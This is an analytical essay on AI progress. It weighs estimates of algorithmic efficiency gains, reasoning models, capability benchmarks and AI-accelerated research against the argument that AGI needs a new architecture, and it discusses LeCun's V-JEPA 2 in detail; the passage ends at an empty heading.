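Gundlach and colleagues infer from their decomposition that future progress may depend on finding new architectures. Their best evidence is the small changes made after 2017. Four of these changes separate the retro transformer from the modern one, and together they improved efficiency by a factor of 1.33 to 2.7 in about six years, or 5 to 18 percent a year. At those rates, a further hundredfold gain would take between 28 and 95 years. If nothing else could improve, a large gain at constant compute would need another architectural change like the transformer.

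But Chinchilla rebalancing, the second-largest item in the decomposition, required no new architecture. It corrected how developers divided compute between model size and training data. Mixture of experts changes one part of the transformer and keeps the rest, including attention. Both improved efficiency more than the ablated refinements did, and researchers found both while working on existing models. The evidence better supports the inference that large efficiency gains come from a few scale-dependent changes, some of them much less radical than the transformer.

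Efficiency is only one source of progress. On the modern transformer's fitted curve, ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by about 19 percent with no new method. Epoch AI, summarising the 2024 study, attributes 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in language models to more compute and data, and 5 to 40 percent to better algorithms. Models can improve for years without any efficiency gain if compute keeps growing. If that growth stops, the case for needing a new method becomes much stronger, although scale-dependent methods may be harder to recognise in the small experiments that researchers could then run.

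The decomposition divides up the gain of existing models over an outdated LSTM, but future gains have to be made over today's transformers, so it can't show what remains to be found. The factor of 352 is evidence that one change can be worth that much at large scale. It is almost no evidence about whether the next hundredfold gain will come from another such change, from ten smaller ones, or from better data and post-training, neither of which Gundlach's experiments measured.

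## Progress since the transformer through accumulated improvements

Language models have improved a great deal since 2018, although the leading models with published designs still build on the transformer. The improvements came from several sources at once, and their gains multiply. Suppose a company trains its next model with five times the compute, while its researchers improve the efficiency of the architecture by a factor of 1.2, the training data by 1.5, and chip use by 1.1. The new model then performs as well as the old recipe would have with about 10 times the compute (5 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.1). Together, the three modest efficiency gains roughly double the effective compute.

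Some gains come after training, when a model uses software tools or writes out more reasoning before it answers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that the model scored 62.7 percent in September 2026 with the standard test software, and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts. The model was the same in both tests, so the difference came from the software.

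### Which improvements have a ceiling

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes sorts the improvements since 2018 into five kinds. He warns that he has never trained a language model, and several of his numbers are guesses.

| Kind of improvement | Examples | Byrnes's estimate of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Core training method | Mixture of experts, better rules for adjusting weights | Under 10× since 2018, beyond the transformer itself |
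| Longer context | Attention that needs less memory | Important, but he has no number |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic | 3× to 20×, depending on how crude the starting point was |
| Data | Expert-written examples, text from larger models | Large, but he has no overall number |
| Changes that efficiency doesn't measure | Training on human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | None |

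The figure of 10 combines a factor of up to 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for the small changes that Gundlach's group tested, and about 2 for changes the group left out. A factor of 10 over eight years is roughly 30 percent a year.

Models gained longer context in several steps. For every earlier token, a transformer stores a separate set of keys and values for each of its parallel attention calculations, which fills the chip's memory when the text is long. In 2019 a new design let all those calculations share one set, which saved memory but made the model worse. Later designs recovered most of the lost quality. Longer context is useful for tasks such as reading a whole software project, but tests on short passages don't measure that benefit.

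Optimisation for hardware has a limit. If a training run uses 40 percent of what its chips could theoretically do, better software can speed it up at most 2.5-fold. Engineers can also store numbers with fewer bits, but never fewer than one. Each new chip and each larger cluster brings new problems, so the work continues indefinitely without the gains accumulating.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. Distilled data doesn't by itself improve the best models, because the small model has to learn from a better one. Data from human experts can improve the best models, and AI companies spend billions of dollars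 a year on it.

### Disagreement over the yearly rate

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year. If efficiency grows 1.3-fold a year, which is Byrnes's rate for the core method, effective compute grows 6.5-fold a year and about 275-fold in three years. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and about 3,400-fold in three years, about 12 times as much as at Byrnes's rate.

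Published estimates spread far wider than that.

| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 1.3× | Core training method since 2018 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | Loss in pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Amodei | 4× | Training methods and better use of hardware |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2× to 50×) | All of training, including data and post-training |

Anson Ho, who led the study behind the threefold estimate and wrote the Epoch AI article, now guesses that efficiency improves tenfold a year. He finds it hard to explain such a large gain by architecture. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold yearly gain implies that it was about a million times as efficient, although the two networks have much in common. He attributes much of the difference to better data and to methods whose benefits depend on scale.

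The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how much less compute later models need to match the first model that reached a given capability level. Later models can learn from the outputs of earlier ones, and estimates usually leave out the compute used to train those earlier models. Catch-up can therefore be fast even if methods at the frontier improve much more slowly.

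Comparisons between individual models can be very misleading. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. A fivefold gain every month would imply a yearly efficiency gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million times.

Another problem is double counting, which Byrnes suspects explains much of Amodei's figure. If a company buys twice as many chips, chip use might fall from 60 percent to 40 because the larger cluster is harder to keep busy. Engineers then spend months getting it back to 60. If the company reports both a doubling of compute and a 1.5-fold gain from better methods, multiplying the two gives a threefold improvement, although useful compute has only doubled.

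### Checks on small models

The programmer Andrej Karpathy has published a small training system called nanochat. For $73, it can train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, halving about every nine months.

Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold gain could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the core method, 2.5 from optimisation and 8 from better data. He chose these factors to be plausible and didn't measure them. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach compares the chips' peak speeds and rental prices and finds that the cost of an operation fell 11-fold between 2019 and 2024. If that figure replaces Byrnes's 6, everything other than hardware contributed about 54-fold instead of 100-fold.

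Gundlach's main evidence is the nanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. Competitors must publish what they changed, so the contest shows in unusual detail how progress accumulates. Most records beat the previous one by a modest margin. Architecture changes contributed the most, according to an AI model's classification that Gundlach spot-checked. Nearly all the time saved since 2024 came from doing fewer operations. Faster software sped up training only about 1.1-fold, perhaps because the starting code was already well optimised.

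Gundlach estimates that efficiency at this scale grew about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, or nearly 30-fold in total. Adding a rough allowance for better data and better use of it raises the rate to about 2.2-fold a year. No step in the contest was comparable to the transformer, so this is good evidence that small gains compound. It is weaker evidence about the largest models, because contestants can tune their entries to one target, and the contest's founder says some of the tricks probably won't work at larger scale. The rate from the contest also implies a 6.8-fold gain for 2019–2023, while experiments by Gundlach's group account for only a 2.9-fold gain. He thinks the group probably missed some innovations.

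*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations from the technical reports of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They range from ways to split text into tokens to methods for spreading a training run over thousands of chips. About half would still have been possible if everyone had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2. A quarter needed almost no compute to develop, because they were faster ways of doing exactly the same calculation.

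A long list of improvements doesn't show that they all mattered equally. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, tested three refinements that help at any scale and got a combined gain of 3.5-fold on a small model. He puts the gain from methods that depend on scale at 10- to 50-fold or more, and concludes that the biggest advances need a lot of compute to develop and validate. The transformer only partly fits that conclusion, because it took little compute to develop, but its full value became apparent only when others scaled it up. By Barnett's count, all the experiments in the original paper took only 4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

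### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, introduced in 2024, was the first prominent reasoning model. It writes a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before giving its answer. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding chains that ended in a good result. This training did not require a new architecture.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much extra pre-training compute would have produced the same gains as reasoning training. The researchers fitted a curve relating the pre-training compute of OpenAI's earlier models to their test scores. They used it to estimate the compute needed to match o1's score, then divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely starting point. The ratio was about 9 on a test of difficult science questions. Across several tests and models, the central estimate was about 10, within a range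 of 1 to 100. Reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to the training compute of the original models.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which let the researchers separate the gain from training from the gain from extra thinking. The two contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would combine a roughly 3.2-fold gain from each. But extended thinking requires more computation for every answer, because the model produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens when using it.

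There is a good case for calling this a breakthrough. One idea produced a tenfold gain, which Epoch AI considers plausibly larger than the transformer's on the same tests. It also seems to have sped up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

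The case against calling the new method a breakthrough is that it relied heavily on existing ones. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and it needed a model that could already produce some correct solutions to reward. Epoch AI doubts that it would have been worth doing with a model as weak as GPT-2. The benefits were also uneven. They were large in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but about a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially none.

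Reasoning training therefore roughly matches the lowest estimates of the transformer's gain, about 8-fold, but falls well short of the 77-fold gain extrapolated for 2017 levels of compute. On checkable tasks, it is a borderline transformer-scale breakthrough. It is also a new training stage for an existing architecture, so people who expect progress to come from present methods would count it as a success for their view. Both sides can fairly claim it, so it shouldn't count as strong evidence for either.

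Part of the speed-up may be temporary. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that Epoch AI expects the rapid growth of reasoning training to run into limits. If reasoning training starts at 20 percent of pre-training compute, a fivefold increase makes the two equal. After that, reasoning training can't keep growing much faster than total training compute.

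### What the capability measures show

Four measures cover different parts of the period.

| Measure | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 126 (GPT-4, March 2023); 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 166 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| METR time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4); 214 minutes (GPT-5) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
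| ARC-AGI-3, standard software | 0.5% (March 2026); 30% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The Epoch index is based on the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, and its latest value comes from Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The earlier horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems, and QbitAI reported the latest score in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

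The table overstates progress in some places and understates it in others. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026 and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the two percentages refer to slightly different tests. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons are currently growing about tenfold a year, but notes that longer thinking may be raising that rate temporarily.

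The Epoch index provides a rough check on the disputed rate of efficiency growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) find in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the index rises about 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI has measured a rise of 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, which would take a 9- to 10-fold yearly increase in effective compute. If compute grew fivefold a year, efficiency grew 1.7- to 2-fold, between the two rates in the three-year example. This probably understates efficiency growth, because comparing across models attributes to compute some of the gain from better methods.

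### Whether AI-run research strengthens compounding

Improvements would accumulate faster if AI systems found more of them. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Those figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but says "We are not there yet" about a system that could design its own successor.

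Outsiders have since looked more closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, after an 11-week investigation. Its main result, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

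This is the best available evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but it is hard to check. The scale is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the released models alone could also fit a single jump followed by the old rate. The faster trend becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

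Faster progress doesn't mean the process can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. Their condition is

(return to research) × (research gain per index point) × 6.5 > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, which makes the return 1. Each additional point on the Epoch index must then raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, over a period in which the models rose 16 points on the index. Even if those reports are accurate, the gain is only about 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the reports are probably too high.

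The answer depends heavily on the rate of efficiency growth, which is disputed. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and research inputs still triple, the return is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, which the reported gains already exceed. If efficiency grows only 1.6-fold a year, the threshold is 36 percent. The tenfold estimate also includes gains from more training compute, and those gains wouldn't continue if compute stopped growing.

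METR's newer figures don't clearly change the conclusion. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. A doubling amounts to at least 15 percent per point only if the newer model is less than five points better. If Anthropic's models now gain about 28 points a year (1.9 times the usual 15), they gain five points in about two months. A doubling over three or four months would then be 7 to 10 percent per point, close to the older estimate.

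Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He calculates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research and that each further improvement is harder to find. He also saw no acceleration in the data of September 2026, though METR's report is evidence against this.

AI might also speed up only some of the work. If training has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, total compute falls to 50.5% of the original. That is just under a twofold gain, and improving the same part further saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check.

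Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. But Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds runaway growth harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, partly because each cycle of the feedback loop takes time. For now, AI-run research is a reason to expect small improvements to arrive faster, but it is too early to assume that they will keep arriving faster without more compute and staff.

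### What could stop it

Money may become a limit within a few years. Barnett cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Fivefold annual growth in compute would then require spending to grow about 3.8-fold a year. If a training run costs $1 billion today, its successor would cost $57 billion in three years and more than $800 billion in five. Revenue would have to rise enormously to justify that spending, so compute growth will probably slow before then.

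Access to sites and electricity could become a constraint sooner in some places. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, by The Economist's count, which Cunningham and colleagues cite.

A lack of data limits progress mainly where answers are hard to check. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate many mathematics problems, keep the solutions that prove correct and train the next model on them. Code works similarly. A business strategy whose results take two years to appear can't be filtered this way, so progress on such tasks could slow even while scores in mathematics keep rising.

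Research also needs compute. The compute used to develop a typical innovation on Barnett's list grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that trend continues to 2028, a typical innovation will take 10²⁴ operations to develop, about 25,000 times as many as the transformer did.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals compute times the quality of the methods, but quality above the level of compute adds nothing. With compute at 100, raising quality from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 leaves capability at 10,000. Real methods are unlikely to have such a strict limit, but they come closer to this case the more their gains depend on scale.

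The disagreement about efficiency would matter much more if compute stopped growing. When compute grows fivefold a year, annual efficiency gains of 1.3-fold produce 69 percent as much progress, on a logarithmic scale, as threefold gains, but with no growth in compute they produce 24 percent as much. Three years of accumulated improvements would multiply efficiency by 2.2 on the lower estimate and by 27 on the higher one.

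## The argument that AI needs another breakthrough

Many researchers doubt that accumulated improvements will ever produce AGI, however fast they arrive. Their argument has three premises:

1. AGI requires abilities that today's models lack, chiefly continual learning, learning from few examples, long-range planning and a causal model of the world (knowing what an action would change).
2. Scaling and refining present models will not supply these abilities.
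3. Only a change as large as the transformer will.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If a reader gives the first a probability of 90 percent, the second 60 percent assuming the first, and the third 50 percent assuming both, the probability that all three are true is 27 percent. Most of the public dispute is about the second premise, but someone who accepts the first two and rejects the third should expect a smaller invention to be enough.

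### What AGI would need

People learn many skills from very little experience. A writer for the publication Transformer needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a Florida licence, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the cars have driven over 130,000 times as far on roads alone.

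That ratio exaggerates the gap. Waymo's cars kept adding miles after they were good enough to carry passengers, so the total is more than they needed to learn. The teenager also has about sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025) that at age five he could probably already recognise cars well enough to drive. He acknowledged that evolution may have given people much of this ability.

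He doesn't think evolution explains people's ability to do mathematics or programming, which our distant ancestors never did and which people still learn quickly. To him, this suggests that people simply have better machine learning. But he adds that human neurons may do more computation than we think, in which case more compute might close part of the gap without a new principle.

AI companies have a good answer to the driving example because they can train a system once and copy it. If 100,000 cars used the same system, the 200 million miles would come to 2,000 miles per car, close to what the teenager drove. A model already trained in law, medicine and programming also has less need to learn them from a few examples.

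Copying doesn't help with knowledge that nobody had when the model was trained, such as a new client's habits or the result of last week's experiment. Sutskever points out that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and do their jobs by learning as they go. He imagines a superintelligence that is closer to a brilliant 15-year-old who can learn any profession than to an expert in all of them.

The strength of the first premise depends on what kind of AI is the goal. Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that he regards learning as synonymous with intelligence, so the premise is true almost by definition for his version of AGI. It is weaker for Amodei's "country of geniuses", because a lot of research and office work uses knowledge that is already written down.

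### What present methods can supply

Sutskever thinks the supply of text for pre-training will run out and that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming everything. We can't use scaling laws to determine whether he is right, because they predict loss, not abilities.

His main complaint is that models generalise far worse than people. In his example, a model asked to fix a bug apologises and introduces a second one, and when he points that out, it brings back the first. He compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. In his view, a classmate who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. Models are an extreme case of the first student, since companies train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

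#### Continual learning

A model's weights stay fixed after training, but it can still use new information by writing notes to a file and later reading them back into its context, the text it works from. Suppose an assistant handles 20,000 words each working day and its context holds a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. A complete record would fill the context in under eight weeks. If the assistant kept only the most useful 1 percent, the context would take 15 years to fill. Hassabis has something like this in mind when he asks for more efficient context windows that store only the important things.

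Notes work well for recording facts but badly for recording skills. A note that a customer hates phone calls takes one line, but it is much harder to write down how an experienced editor picks the best clip from an interview. The medical program of the 1970s failed on the same kind of knowledge. Language models have more options than that program did, because they can imitate examples in their context, and developers can retrain them every few months on the experience they have collected.

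Hassabis doesn't think this is enough. In January 2026 he called Google's Personal Intelligence, which lets its assistant use a person's own data, "baby steps", and said that ideally the model itself would change over time. DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned that way in board games, but he wasn't sure whether its methods would work in the messier real world. In December 2025 Altman predicted that the next big breakthrough would come when AI has "infinite, perfect memory", The Independent reported. He wants a system that remembers every detail of a person's life. Better notes could provide much of that, but perhaps little of the change in the model itself that Hassabis wants.

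#### Planning and cause

Planning is a weaker example for the sceptics, because present methods have been extending it rapidly. The time horizon METR measures has grown from minutes to at least 16 hours since GPT-4, with no new architecture. Hassabis's example of a long plan is spending four years on a degree to get a better job in ten. Four years of work at 2,000 hours a year is 500 times as long as 16 hours, or nine more doublings. The trend may not continue that far, and METR requires success only half the time.

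The evidence on causal models is mixed. Hassabis sees the beginnings of one in DeepMind's video generator Veo, which has learned roughly how light, liquids and objects behave. He acknowledges that its errors can compound over a long plan. If a model predicts each step correctly 99 percent of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it gets 100 steps in a row right only 37 percent of the time.

Some researchers think AI systems can't learn enough just by watching. The chapter on robots in AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that passive systems typically learn correlations, while a system that acts can test its ideas about what causes what and revise them. But the chapter says a body isn't strictly necessary for this. A language model that runs a program, sees it fail and changes one line is already doing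 a simple experiment.

Continual learning is therefore the best support for the second premise. Notes and retraining partly substitute for it, but neither lets a model get better at a job the way a new employee does over six months.

### Tests that were supposed to be out of reach

Sceptics have a poor record when they name particular things that language models can't do. In January 2022, LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots soon answered such questions correctly.

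Milder doubts have also become outdated quickly. Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*, that anyone could find an obvious flaw in a chatbot within minutes, such as a high school maths problem it couldn't solve or a basic game it couldn't play. By September 2026, 16 months later, the best model had nearly saturated FrontierMath and was doing well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. But these scores don't show that any model meets Hassabis's standard for AGI, which was that a team of experts should need a couple of months to find such a flaw.

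The sceptics reply that passing a test doesn't show that a model has the ability the test was meant to measure. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argued in 2019 that enough training data can make a system skilled at almost any task, so intelligence should mean how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Sutskever suspects that companies, wanting good scores when they release a model, inadvertently build practice tasks that resemble the tests. Combined with weak generalisation, that would explain why models do so well on hard tests but repeatedly fail to fix a bug.

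The reply is reasonable, but if sceptics apply it to every test that a model passes, no result could count against their view. It is more useful as a prediction that models will start badly on each new kind of test, then improve quickly as companies train them for it, without getting much better at anything else. The leading models did start near zero on ARC-AGI-3. But models have been improving on a wide range of tests at once, which fits less well with the prediction that they won't get much better at anything else.

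Sutskever also finds it strange that AI's economic effect is so far behind its test scores. This gap is weak evidence that AI lacks some ability, because electric motors also had little economic effect for decades after manufacturers knew how well they worked.

### What LeCun would build instead

LeCun's proposal is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious test of it, on video. LeCun co-wrote the paper, mostly with researchers at Meta.

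Training goes as follows.

1. The system cuts a short video clip into patches, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long. A 16-frame clip of 256 by 256 pixels makes 2,048 patches.
2. It removes some of the patches. A network called the encoder turns each remaining patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives these embeddings and the positions of the missing patches, and predicts the embedding of each missing patch.
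4. A slowly updated copy of the encoder processes the complete clip. Its embeddings of the missing patches are the right answers.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce the difference.

In symbols, the loss is

‖P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)‖₁,

where x is the clip with patches removed, y the complete clip, m the positions of the missing patches, E the encoder, P the predictor and Ē the slow copy. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences, counted only over the missing patches.

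If the encoder gave every patch the same embedding, prediction would be perfect but useless. To prevent this, training treats the slow copy's outputs as fixed, and the copy's weights follow a running average of the encoder's.

Predicting text is easier than predicting video in one respect. A language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens and can give each one a probability, but there is no comparable list of everything that might happen next in a video. A model that predicts pixels has to estimate the position of every leaf on a tree. JEPA can omit the leaves from its embeddings and keep the path of a passing car. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a shift from generative to predictive learning.

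The drawback is that the system cannot later use any detail missing from its embeddings. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that its abilities depend on what the embeddings capture.

#### What V-JEPA 2 showed

The team trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. The encoder beat the previous best model by 44 percent at predicting a person's next action in kitchen videos, but its top five guesses included the right action only 39.7 percent of the time.

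The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and records of the arm's movements. This predictor estimates how a given movement will change the scene's embedding. The system receives a picture of the goal, samples many sequences of movements, predicts where each would lead and keeps those that end closest to the goal. It then samples new sequences around those and repeats this several times. It carries out only the first movement before planning again from what the camera shows, which limits the compounding of errors.

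The system worked on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. In three reaching tests, it got within 4 centimetres of the target point. It could also pick up unfamiliar objects and put them somewhere else.

Sixty-two hours is close to the teenager's 50 hours of driving, but the preparation was much longer. A 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 93,000 hours. The encoder was trained on about eleven times that many hours of video, and it learned a far simpler skill.

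#### What it left open

V-JEPA 2 provides little evidence about most of the missing abilities. For picking up and placing an object, people gave the system pictures of two intermediate stages, first with the object in the gripper and then with it near its destination. The system worked toward the first stage for four steps, the second for ten and the final goal for four, so the researchers had done the long-range part of the planning. The experiments also didn't include continual learning, since the encoder stayed frozen while the new predictor was trained.

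LeCun's full design has a second part that acts, learns from the consequences and applies the lessons elsewhere. According to the publication Transformer, his startup AMI Labs hopes such systems could eventually go well beyond moving a cup across a table and simulate cause and effect in abstract matters, such as how to enter a new market.

The system also departs less from present methods than its reputation suggests. The encoder and both predictors are transformers, so LeCun's proposal replaces word prediction but keeps the network design. The researchers also improved it by familiar means, using more video, a larger encoder, longer training and higher resolution to raise average accuracy on six classification tests by 4 points, to 88.2 percent. If JEPA succeeds, it will partly support the view that progress comes from compounding on existing methods.

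### Whether a smaller change would do

The third premise has the least support. It requires that no change smaller than the transformer could produce the missing abilities, and nobody can check every such change.

People who think AI needs another breakthrough can point to proven limits of the transformer. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach argues that the transformer's worst properties follow from its mathematics, so better data and engineering can't remove them. His first example is that the computation needed for attention rises steeply as texts get longer.

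However, that limit is only on how much computation is needed. Attention over a text ten times as long takes 100 times the computation, and compute growing fivefold a year increases 100-fold in just under three years. A system that keeps good notes may not need the longer text. Proofs of this kind would support the premise much better if they ruled out an ability that AGI needs, regardless of how much computation is available.

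Hassabis's own examples also suggest that a smaller change could matter a great deal. He told Kantrowitz in 2025 that DeepMind's chess and Go systems played at about master level when they went with their first idea, and far above the world champion when they could search ahead. Search required no change to the network, yet it added more than 600 Elo points, enough to win about 97 percent of the available points in a match. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said a system without search would have needed 5,000 times as much training to match one with search.

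Defenders of the premise can answer, as Hassabis does, that board games have exact rules, so a program can look many moves ahead without error. When Kantrowitz asked whether Deep Think, Google's method of running several lines of reasoning in parallel, was one of the advances that AGI needs, Hassabis said it was "maybe part of one". He seems to count an improvement in reasoning towards his one or two breakthroughs, even if the architecture stays the same. Yet TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen* reports him asking for transformer-level breakthroughs. These statements are hard to reconcile unless he judges a breakthrough's size by its results.

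Sutskever's position is harder to assess because he has not disclosed the important part, a principle that he thinks better generalisation requires. He told Patel that circumstances made it hard to discuss. The principle goes beyond a better value function, a running estimate of how well a model is doing, which he would also like models to have. In today's reinforcement learning, he says, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a grade, whereas a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. But he also says that a model without a value function could do all the same things more slowly, so a better one would only make models more efficient.

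### Who believes what

The best-known advocates and opponents differ more than the usual division into two camps suggests.

| Person | Date | Position | Is a breakthrough necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 2025 | Scaling language models alone won't reach human-level AI | Yes |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | The age of scaling is over and research matters most again | Yes, in how models generalise |
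| Chollet | June 2024 | Language models are a detour on the way to AGI | Yes |
| Marcus | March 2026 | Scaling won't reach AGI, so the field should look for new architectures | Yes |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | One or two more big innovations are probably needed | Probably |
| Altman | March 2026 | Another architecture as good as the transformer exists | He didn't say |
| Amodei | Early 2026 | Training plus context may be enough | Perhaps not |

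Hassabis is unsure whether large models will be enough for AGI. He has reportedly given even odds that transformers alone will suffice, and guessed that fewer than five breakthroughs remain. But he says he is sure that large models will be a key component, and he rejects LeCun's view that they are a dead end.

Altman's remark is the most widely misread. Asked by students which area of research seems undervalued today, he bet that there is another architecture to find that would be as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs, and he suggested using AI to help look for it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats the answer as a retreat from Altman's claim, 14 months earlier, that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But Altman was betting on what researchers might find, and knowing how to build AGI doesn't rule out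 finding a much better method.

Marcus's other evidence is weaker. He cites Elon Musk's admission that xAI was "not built right" and Mark Zuckerberg's delay of a Meta model, but these may only show that their companies had problems. He also observes correctly that scaling hasn't produced AGI, but this would be true at any time before AGI arrived, whichever side was right.

#### The AAAI survey

In the AAAI report's survey of its research community, 76 percent of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

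The survey had 475 respondents. About 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, and a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about, and 55 percent chose reasoning while 31 percent chose robots and other embodied systems. The AGI result may therefore come from far fewer than 475 people, and it may overrepresent those with strong opinions on the subject.

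The question's wording matters more than the sample, because someone who expects success from new training stages, better data and memory tools could reasonably answer that scaling is unlikely to be enough. "Unlikely" could also mean anything from 5 to 40 percent. The result supports part of the second premise and doesn't bear on the third.

The answers are also old, since AAAI's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. In the same survey, 62 percent of respondents thought a system would need to be at least half symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic, to reach human-level reasoning. Language models have since improved greatly at mathematics, and some of those respondents would presumably answer differently today.

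### Interests on both sides

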